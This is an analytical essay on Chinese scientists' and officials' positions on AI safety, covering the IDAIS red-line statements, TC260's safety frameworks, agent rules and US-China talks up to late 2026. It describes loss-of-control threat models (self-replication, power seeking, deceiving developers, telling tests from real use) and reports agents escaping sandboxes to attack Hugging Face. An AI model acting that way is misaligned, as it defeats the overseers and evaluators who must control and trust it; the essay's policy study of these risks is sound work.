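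The signatories wrote that AI might pose an existential risk within decades, because criminals could misuse it and future systems might escape human control. They asked governments to register every model above a certain capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and government agencies to fund safety research in at least the same proportion. They also wanted "clear red lines", which they did not specify, and said that any system that crossed one should be shut down at once along with all its copies.

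Five months later 24 people signed a second statement in Beijing, and just over half of them worked at Chinese institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement: AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help. This includes building a new system that is as capable or more so.
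2. Power seeking: AI systems should not act to increase their own power and influence "unduly".
3. Weapons: AI systems should not give anyone substantially more ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks: AI systems should be unable to carry out, by themselves, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
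5. Deception: AI systems should be unable to mislead their designers or regulators consistently about whether they could or would cross one of the other lines.

The rule on power seeking forbids an action, while most of the others forbid an ability. A regulator can test for an ability before release, but an action may appear only once the system is in use. The word "unduly" is also hard to apply, since an AI agent that obtains a password to finish a task has gained a little power. The rule on improvement lets AI systems help design their successors as long as people approve and take part, which is close to the one exception Gao Wen allowed in 2026 when he rejected a slowdown. The rule on deception protects the other four, because a system that could hide its abilities could pass the tests for them.

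To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to immediately register the models and the largest training runs. They also proposed that a country have access to global markets only if an international audit found its AI rules adequate. Developers would have to show, with experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems could not cross a line. The signatories repeated the demand that developers and government funders spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

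The next day the group presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account published by FAR.AI, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This did not commit them to anything.

Zeng Yi, who signed in Beijing, also thinks that red lines are not enough. In his lecture slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he treats preventing risks as the passive part of the task and wants researchers to work actively on how people and machines could live together. He asks what would happen if an AI that can evolve learned to exploit human limitations. A list of forbidden abilities would do little against a system that could gain new ones after testing.

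### Venice: who would enforce the lines

In Venice in September 2024, about 30 people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They asked governments to cooperate on safety even while competing over capabilities, and in the longer term to set up an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. The statement includes three proposals for achieving these goals.

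The signatories put emergency preparedness first, arguing that states need it no matter when advanced AI arrives. Each country would have an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would link these authorities. Together they would agree on a minimum set of measures, such as registering models, reporting incidents and setting tripwires, which are danger signs agreed in advance that trigger a response.

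The safety assurance framework would create a procedure for applying the Beijing red lines. Regulators and scientists would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above one would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe, as engineers do in other industries where failures can kill people. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims, and a state could require experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Monitoring would continue afterwards, and a system would shut down if it detected that it was running outside its approved conditions.

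Two published versions of the text set different standards for a safety case. The IDAIS version requires the developer to provide a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, while the version printed by Gardels requires the developer to show "a low probability of harm" in a transparent way. The versions also differ on how much AI research and development spending should go to independent safety research. The IDAIS version calls for "a significant fraction", and the Gardels version calls for a third, which matters because anyone can check whether a government has reached a third.

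The last proposal was research on verification, meaning ways for one party to check another's claims about its AI without having to trust the other party. The signatories hoped that states could one day use audits, software records and features built into AI chips to check developers and eventually each other.

### Shanghai and London: deception, then misuse

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists focused on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, and on deception as a sign of it. Bengio took part remotely, according to Huanqiu's *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (2025). Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory co-hosted the meeting, attended but is not on the published list of signatories, although two of his researchers are.

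The argument is that AI is approaching human intelligence and may surpass it, and that some existing systems have already deceived their developers and undermined attempts to control them. More intelligent systems might therefore escape control altogether, or help someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. AI Safety in China noted that some of these risks were now described as already present, whereas earlier statements had placed most of them in the future.

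The last step is the weakest. Experiments show that a system can deceive its developers, but researchers still need to find out how often this would happen in ordinary use, and better training might make it rarer. However, the signatories do not need to predict disaster, because deception makes test results weaker evidence, as Yao had warned, and the scientists in Beijing had already placed the burden of proof on developers.

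The Shanghai signatories asked for rigorous testing and monitoring by developers before and after release, red lines that other countries could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. The first request is in some tension with their argument, since deception by AI systems undermines testing. Research on safe design is meant to provide an alternative, but it will take time. Yicai Global and Huanqiu both presented the Shanghai statement as the first global call of its kind to keep AI aligned and under human control. The Ditchley signatories had asked for both in 2023, but the evidence in the Shanghai statement was new.

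The scientists again met officials. Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary on 24 July, during the dialogue, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). He also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and said that AI "must remain under human control". The official accounts of these meetings do not specify which risks they discussed.

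The London statement of April 2026 is mainly about people misusing AI. The full text appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year, groups or individuals with very few resources would be able to launch some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage. They thought biological attacks would follow more slowly.

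Their requests were the most detailed so far. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write those levels into a legal compact. They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models to repair weaknesses, and to check the identity of other users. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from its training data. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

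In the English text, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

In Beijing two years earlier, the scientists had written that no AI should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack by itself. In London they wrote that some systems could already complete attacks that used to take specialists weeks, and could exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. That is close to what the Beijing statement ruled out, though a system that attacks on a user's orders is not fully autonomous. The London text never mentions red lines or the immediate shutdown that the Ditchley signatories wanted. Its signatories asked for tests, access controls and delays, and mentioned loss of control only as one of the larger dangers to come. Perhaps they thought the two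 governments would cooperate more readily against terrorists than against a hypothetical loss of control, or the older demand may have looked hopeless by then.

### Which requests anyone took up

A similar rule may have originated elsewhere, so it helps to check the dates and who was involved. The best example is the risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its red lines largely overlap with the Beijing list, and it adds early-warning indicators, as the Venice signatories proposed. Two researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, signed the Shanghai statement the same month the framework was published.

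The design originated outside the dialogues, though. Zhou had proposed yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024, two months before Venice, and the Venice signatories said they were building on AI companies' voluntary policies. The dialogues probably helped Chinese researchers adopt an idea that was already in circulation.

The Venice signatories also asked states to fund AI safety institutes properly. China introduced its counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Yao and Zeng, who signed in Venice, help to lead it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its introduction a pivotal moment but expect substantial difficulties at home. Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said in July 2025 that several institutions had set it up "with the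 support of the government", which leaves its budget unclear.

China's governance plan of July 2025 came from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Like the Venice proposals, it includes emergency response, sharing information about threats and mutual recognition of safety tests. But AI Safety in China pointed out that the organisers published the plan under the conference's name and did not identify a government body to carry it out. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke about early warning, emergency response and keeping AI "always under human control", DW reported. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* found it unclear whether China's leaders were worried about misalignment as safety researchers use the word.

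The demand that a third of research budgets go to safety has had the least success. At a Concordia AI forum at the World AI Conference, a speaker who supported red lines suggested 10%. By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary commitments that cover safety teams and testing but set no share of spending. No government is known to have made market access depend on an international audit. Registration is a less clear case. China already had a filing requirement for public chatbots before the Ditchley meeting, but it mostly concerns the chatbots' output, while the scientists wanted a register of dangerous abilities.

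### Whose agreement, and how anyone would check it

The statements have few signatories, and the organisers chose whom to invite. None of the four published lists includes Gao Wen, Gong Ke or Zhu Songchun, who have doubted the case for a slowdown or the predictions behind it. People who think extreme risk is a distraction have little reason to attend a three-day meeting about it in Venice. The statements therefore don't show what most Chinese scientists believe.

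A person can accept the red lines and still oppose a slowdown. Xue Lan signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and in December 2026 he chaired the Hong Kong panel that rejected American calls to slow down. These positions are consistent because the signatories mainly asked for tests, limits and proof of safety, and did not ask for a general pause. MIRI's demand for an international halt goes well beyond anything Xue signed.

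The signatories also do not speak for their states. The dialogues are designed this way, since people who spoke for governments would have to defend official positions, but it makes a signature weak evidence of what an institution will do. Two staff members of CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. In November, CAICT analysts gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority. Pugwash could be cited in reply, since its participants did not speak for their states either, but governments wanted the treaties that Gardels lists.

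Verification is the hardest problem, as the scientists acknowledged by asking for research on it. Seismographs can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but a training run produces no such signal, and a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. An audit requires a rival state to open its laboratories. Software records can be altered, and monitoring through chips only works if both sides trust whoever designed the chip. Even an inspector with full access could still be deceived.

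In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua research centre, Dong argues that Chinese and American scientists should work on verification together. They could decide which abilities to test and how to test them without exposing trade secrets or model weights. Dong accepts that some questions would remain political, such as where to set the red lines and where the test data should come from. In Dong's view, imperfect verification would still help if it made cheating harder and more expensive. That standard is sensible for incident reports or routine safety tests, but less reassuring for a system that could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody cheats.

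### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

Many of the same people have taken part in other joint projects. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), published in *Science* two months after the Beijing meeting, warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue were among its co-authors.

In May 2025 an international group of researchers published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They tried to agree on what scientists should work on, including ways to measure risks and build reliable systems, and gave the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own section. Governments can support this work without restricting anything. Xue explained to Euronews (2025) why rivals might cooperate: "Rival governments also don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries."

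This makes the Singapore Consensus easier to support than the Beijing statement, but probably less useful if the world needs limits soon. Researchers can agree to study how an AI might escape control without agreeing that it is likely or that anyone should delay a model. The two efforts still depend on each other, since nobody can enforce a red line on deception until researchers know how to detect it.

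The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence led by Bengio. Its second edition came out on 3 February 2026 with the backing of more than 30 countries, according to Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International. Fattahi lists among its main findings that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools could be misused, and that some models have learned to tell a safety test from real use. The second finding supports the Shanghai argument about deception, but the two are not wholly independent, because Bengio signed the Shanghai statement.

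The United States did not endorse the 2026 report. Its demands are unlikely to be the reason, because policy recommendations are outside its scope, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government that will not endorse a summary of the evidence is unlikely to accept the audits and market penalties that the Beijing signatories proposed.

Technical cooperation has been easier. Contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the sequel to the 2025 document, include three Chinese signatories of the Shanghai statement: Xu Wei of Tsinghua, Pan Xudong of Fudan University and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Employees of Huawei, Ant Group and Microsoft also contributed.

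## The Chinese state: a risk to be governed, not a reason to slow down

China's government has signed warnings about AI since governments first met to discuss them. By MIRI's count, thirty countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit in November 2023. A month earlier, in its Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese foreign ministry had supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI and encouraged "the use of AI technologies to prevent AI risks".

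Neither text required China to limit anything, so neither is much evidence of what officials feared. But the line about using AI against AI risks helps explain what they have done since. If better AI is supposed to provide part of the protection, then halting development, which MIRI wants governments to be able to do, would also remove that protection.

### Three editions of a safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains Chinese officials' longest discussion of loss of control. It is non-binding guidance that TC260 issues under the direction of the internet regulator, the CAC. Its three editions came out in September of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

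The 2024 edition sorted risks into three groups, according to Geopolitechs. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data. Application risks come from its use, such as deepfakes (convincing faked video or audio) and help with nuclear or biochemical weapons. Derivative risks are indirect effects on society. Loss of control was the extreme case in this group, which also covered lost jobs, the electricity that data centres consume, and students losing their creativity by relying too much on AI.

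CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report, states that the drafters would not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. They were claiming that this is possible, with almost no indication of how likely it is. The steps resemble MIRI's argument, except that MIRI's doesn't require self-awareness, only a goal and enough ability to pursue it. Adding self-awareness probably makes the danger look further off, since nobody knows how to build a self-aware machine or how to recognise one.

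China's national computer emergency response team organised research institutes and companies to write the 2025 edition. In their scenario, AI might now go through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources, copied itself and sought power, which is close to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. They also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle guards against threats to human survival, and referred to "AI breaking loose".

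The 2025 edition gives developers much more to do than the 2024 edition did. Geopolitechs compares the 2024 edition to a declaration and the 2025 edition to an instruction manual, with over 30 measures covering research, deployment, operation and use. Under the 2025 edition, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model, check outside tools for weaknesses before a system uses them, and keep logs while it runs. Systems should also have kill switches. The drafters began looking for ways to grade risks, but they still gave no probability for an AI takeover.

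These measures are poorly suited to the new scenario. A kill switch and the ability to roll back to an earlier version are useful when operators can see that a system has failed. After a sudden leap in intelligence, the operators might notice too late, or the system might already have copied itself elsewhere. If the drafters took the leap seriously, one would expect them to limit the training that could cause it, but none of the measures Geopolitechs describes does so.

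TC260 issued the 2026 edition shortly before President Xi Jinping's September trip to Washington, and Concordia AI read it for clues to his meeting with President Donald Trump. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape from sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them, and attack working systems outside. This had already happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

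### How urgent the state thinks it is

AI Safety in China reported that in November 2025, two months after the second edition of the framework, analysts at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. Their assessment comes closer than an official list of hazards to showing which ones officials would fund first.

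This is a reasonable way to divide limited attention. CAICT had just shown that non-experts could get working attack code from Chinese coding models, and a regulator with a few dozen specialists should probably fix that before preparing for a machine that does not exist. CAICT's 2026 *AI safety governance report* for industry (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*) also suggests that ordinary safety is far from solved. Its preface describes defences as still exploratory and testing as harder than in traditional cybersecurity. It compares AI's spread through the economy to a flywheel that must have a "safety core" inside it, an image that does not involve slowing the wheel.

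The phrase "near term" is the weak point in CAICT's ranking, because some safeguards take years to develop and waiting until a danger is close may mean starting too late. The scientists who met in Venice made this argument when they asked governments to prepare for emergencies no matter when advanced AI arrives. The ranking also predates the events of July 2026. The Hugging Face attack does not refute it, since an agent that breaks out of a test is far from a human-level AI that nobody can stop, but the attack makes "unlikely in the near term" harder to assume. Concordia AI, which independently tests leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

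Other central documents also cover AI risks unevenly. The newsletter AI Safety in China considered a government white paper from around the same time as the CAICT ranking to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight how AI could add to chemical risks. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters did not mention risks driven by AI. The newsletter suggested this was because China had led an international workshop on AI and chemical safety and may have wanted to advertise it.

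The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is called a research network in Chinese, and its members are existing institutions such as CAICT. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang 汪, 2025) reports that CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of a set of company safety commitments at the association's session in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, with new wording on preventing frontier risks. CAICT therefore asked companies in July to promise to prevent frontier risks, and in November it ranked the most extreme of those risks fairly low. These positions are compatible, because a company can sign a promise about a distant danger without changing its plans for the year.

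Geopolitechs expected the association to lose its international role to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted since 2025. Singer and colleagues had already pointed to geopolitical tension as a challenge for the association. If Geopolitechs is right, China would be represented on AI safety by an organisation of states that covers much more than frontier risk, instead of by a network of researchers.

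### Xi's statement and the rules for agents

In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said that the authorities should pay close attention to intrinsic and derivative risks and that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the Reuters report. "Intrinsic" and "derivative" match two of the three risk groups in TC260's framework, which is decent evidence that the regulators' technical work reaches Xi, or at least his speechwriters.

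It is harder to say what Xi meant by "human control," which can describe a president's decision to fire a nuclear weapon, a user's power to stop a shopping agent, or a future in which machines do not rule people. He did not have to choose among these meanings. He made four general points on AI, and risk came after openness and innovation-driven development.

Chinese regulators have been more specific about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps with less supervision than a chatbot. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. They must also guard against poisoned training data and manipulated algorithms. Users should have the final say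 and know which decisions an agent has made on its own.

The word "operational" makes this a much narrower idea than the one in the framework. It would cover an agent that deletes a company's records because it misread an instruction, with no desire for power involved. This narrower risk is easier to regulate because it leaves evidence, and an inspector can ask a developer to show that the block works. Regulating it may also be useful practice for the larger problem, since a developer who can't interrupt a malfunctioning travel-booking agent is unlikely to be able to interrupt a more capable system.

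The rule about the final say is probably the hardest to apply. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong 钟, 2026), published on the website of Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, notes that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never thought of. Each output may be harmless even when the result is not. Users who have to approve every step will soon stop reading the steps, but if they approve only the goal, they have not really decided how the agent reaches it.

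Officials have also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If finished, it would be binding, unlike the frameworks. Broader law is further away. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into AI legislation. Legislators added AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law in the previous round but created no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. TC260 published a guide to classifying and responding to AI incidents in September 2025, so parts of an emergency system exist on paper.

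### What Qiushi's "intelligence explosion" means

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The translation is uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand the original phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which could mean rapid progress in general, without machines improving themselves.

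People disagree about whether the article signals policy. One reason to think it does is that Qiushi, the journal that published it, exists to explain the leadership's thinking to Party members. Its editors are unlikely to have printed a sentence about human survival by accident. The article also fits a sequence that runs from the "leap" in the 2025 framework to Xi's remarks in July. The timing is another reason, since the article appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, with AI on the agenda.

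The timing could also weaken the case. A warning published just before a summit may be meant to show Americans that China is a serious partner in the talks. Some readers may instead take it as the journal's own view, but even then the article does not call for slowing down. Qiushi also prints articles with other emphases, such as *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), published six months earlier, in which Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, discussed AI as a driver of industrial transformation and a strategic question for the country.

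Coverage in other official outlets over the following days does not look like a change of line. On 26 November Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains officials, carried a front-page article by Fu Xiaoqiang. He heads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the intelligence services. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he thought technology was advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it, and told leaders to prepare for the worst. But the dangers he described were deepfakes, biased algorithms, the manipulation of people's minds and attacks that spread from one system to another. He wanted faster legislation, stronger central leadership by the Party and a national network that uses AI to detect threats in real time. The network is a larger version of the foreign ministry's 2023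 idea.

Ten days after Qiushi's warning, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* ridiculed a New York Times opinion article that predicted China would soon panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times called the prediction fiction and described Chinese public debate as "notably more clear-eyed". A state newspaper would probably not have mocked the idea of alarm so soon if Party leaders had wanted officials to take Qiushi's warning as an instruction.

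Earlier in 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's discussion said that the government had raised AI safety as a topic to think through but had not made up its mind. That still seems right after the Qiushi article. The article makes it easier for Party writers to discuss extinction, which matters because officials watch what others are allowed to say. It would be stronger evidence of a decision if the same words appeared in a text that a ministry has to enforce, such as the agent standard or a future AI law.

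### The official case against slowing down

Chinese officials and state media responded to the American proposals within two days. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI supported him. On Sunday a Global Times editorial accused Anthropic of using a "Cold War playbook" to keep China out of AI governance. On Monday China Daily called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared them to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

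Guo and the two newspapers mainly attacked motives, but they didn't deny that AI could escape control. Global Times argued that if China were excluded, everyone would repeat more mistakes and the risk of losing control would grow.

Zhong gave a fuller argument in July, in the article about the attack on Hugging Face, comparing OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong takes the larger danger seriously, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control, and Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paperclips because it has no other goal. Zhong also cites a sceptic, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. The article concludes that more and more people regard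 loss of control as a real risk.

Zhong says that people should never refuse to develop and use AI, and should speed up its governance while they develop it. In Zhong's account, European regulators are so strict that they hold back invention, while the United States leaves too much to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong cites the Hugging Face attack as proof of the American failing. On this view, Chinese policy is the sensible middle, with legal rules, monitoring, early warning and emergency response all built as the technology advances.

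The strongest argument for this position is that people learn to control agents by building and using them. Researchers who stop building agents stop finding out how they fail, and they cannot write a good standard for a product that nobody uses. China also has a great deal to lose from delay, because since early 2026 the government has pushed to put AI into every industry and make it a new source of growth. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, thinks officials are focused on a long contest over whose technology the developing world will use, so they do not need to be first to build the best model. On that view, rules that make agents safer would set China back little compared with a general pause, which would set it back a lot.

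Open models also support the case, because defenders sometimes need the same abilities that frighten people. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the work.

But in August, when Chinese rules on agents were already three months old, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. This undercut the argument that American policy caused the July attack. More likely, both countries' models are now good enough to find weaknesses in the environments built to contain them, whichever government regulates their makers.

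Governing while developing also assumes that mistakes come early and are small enough to learn from. This is a fair assumption about agents that delete files, but not about the framework's sudden leap, where the first serious mistake might leave no chance to learn from it. Chinese officials have published both ideas without explaining how they fit together.

### Who gets to define the risk

An essay by CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, makes a calmer version of the complaint about American motives. It notes that an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, both issued by the Trump administration in June 2026, put AI safety "firmly within a national security framework". If safety belongs to national security, then deciding what counts as a risk becomes part of the US-China rivalry. A government that describes the main danger as hostile states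 obtaining powerful models also justifies keeping chips and models away from them.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the state security minister Chen Yixin published an article on AI in a magazine managed by the CAC. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that Chen first warned that "hostile forces" would use faked images and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion wars". He also warned of foreign spies using AI to collect state secrets, and complained that countries with a lead in AI may invoke national security to impose controls and monopolise standards. Chen's article did not mention the calls to slow down, and nothing suggests that he timed it as an answer to them.

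Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a New York Times report in Spanish, adds that Chen wanted more Party control over AI and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the newspaper that Chinese officials were treating AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian task, and would never trade political security for an international agreement. So each government treats the other's best models as part of the danger. Tse gave Reuters a milder description, saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

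### Would a slowdown protect American dominance?

The charge that Americans invented the pause to keep their lead over China is more plausible for some kinds of slowdown than for others. If the leading American companies slow down alone, China catches up. Many Americans oppose a slowdown for this reason, and the New York Times article that Global Times ridiculed tried to reassure them. It is hard to believe that Americans would invent a pause to keep their lead if it would hand that lead to China.

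If everyone paused at the same moment, American companies would stay ahead and Chinese companies would have to accept second place for as long as the pause lasted. The charge that a slowdown protects the American lead is stronger still if only one group of countries slows down while chip controls continue. Amodei's September proposal was for coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies, so China Daily's remark about who was included was accurate. Some Americans also say openly that talks and pressure should go together. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Chinese negotiators will not act in good faith on safety and that only a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure on export controls" will change their calculations.

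Trump's response counts heavily against the idea that the proposed slowdown is an American plan. According to a headline in The Straits Times, he rejected the warnings in order to keep the lead over China. He would presumably have welcomed a slowdown if he thought it would protect American dominance. The companies that proposed it were also asking for limits on themselves.

The best reply to the charge is probably to judge the proposal separately from who belongs to it. If the objection is that China was left out, Chinese officials could propose a version that binds both countries and eases chip controls. Neither Guo nor the newspapers did so in their reported September replies. They may have thought that nobody in Washington would accept it, which is easy to understand after the November export rules.

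Officials in Beijing also use controls when it suits them. In an October 2026 briefing on new Chinese export controls on AI, Concordia AI judged that the controls would not end the release of open-weight models.

### The chatbots that waited in 2023

The Chinese government has held back AI products once before. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies prepared their own chatbots but delayed launching them for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. The rules took effect that August, and several major products came out soon afterwards. Reuters presents this as evidence that Chinese officials can delay deployment when they think governance has fallen behind.

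Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a pattern in which Party leaders loosen control and use technology for growth when they feel behind, and tighten ideological control when they feel strong. In early 2023 they felt behind and wanted flexible rules so that Chinese companies could catch up with OpenAI, which makes it surprising that the companies still waited. One explanation is that leaders put control of what chatbots tell the public before everything else. Another is that a delay of a few months seemed minor because the companies could keep training their models in the meantime.

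That makes the delay quite similar to one part of Amodei's plan, the wait of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new abilities. Chinese regulators would not need new powers to impose something like it, since companies already have to file a model with the CAC before its public launch. This also gives some support to the prediction that Global Times called fiction, because officials who made companies wait over politically sensitive answers could make them wait over cyberattacks. Schaefer counts a "willingness to slow model releases" among the features of current Chinese policy.

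But the 2023 delay is a poor precedent for dealing with loss of control, because it concerned the public launch and a dangerous system may do harm before that. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased and escaped while OpenAI was testing it, so a check before release would not have helped. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would apply to work inside the laboratory, which Chinese regulators have shown much less interest in slowing.

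### Talks with the United States, 2024 to 2026

Any slowdown covering both the United States and China would have to be negotiated by their governments. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. American officials brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for about two years.

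The talks started again because the technology had become more alarming. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public for fear that hackers would exploit it. Trump visited Beijing in May, and the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, suggested that the two countries race each other to be safer and "check brakes before setting off", implying that both would continue to develop AI.

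| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Little; later that year, human control over nuclear weapons | Whether talks would continue |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start an official AI dialogue | Its subjects and participants |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and a further exchange in November | What counts as an incident |
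| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation on AI, without details | Whether the channel works; chips |

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote during the May summit that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk frameworks that the United States defined alone. Writers at CICIR, Fu's think tank, were more urgent. They warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and that only China and the United States could bring other countries toward effective rules. The account of Fu's November article for Party officials does not mention loss of control.

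Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes unofficial meetings of scientists and policy experts that have continued quietly for several years and cover loss of control, along with AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats. The official agenda has been narrower. Terrorists with a powerful model threaten both governments, so they are an easier subject to discuss than the behaviour of each country's own laboratories.

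In Washington in September, the Chinese and American presidents agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to the Chinese foreign ministry. Many had in mind the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if a similar agent got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. The victim might take it for a deliberate attack by the other government, which currently has no good way to prove otherwise. A hotline could help, even if neither side changed how it builds AI. But Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, pointed out that the agreement would depend on who answers, and on whether a stolen model or an AI-driven market crash counts as an incident.

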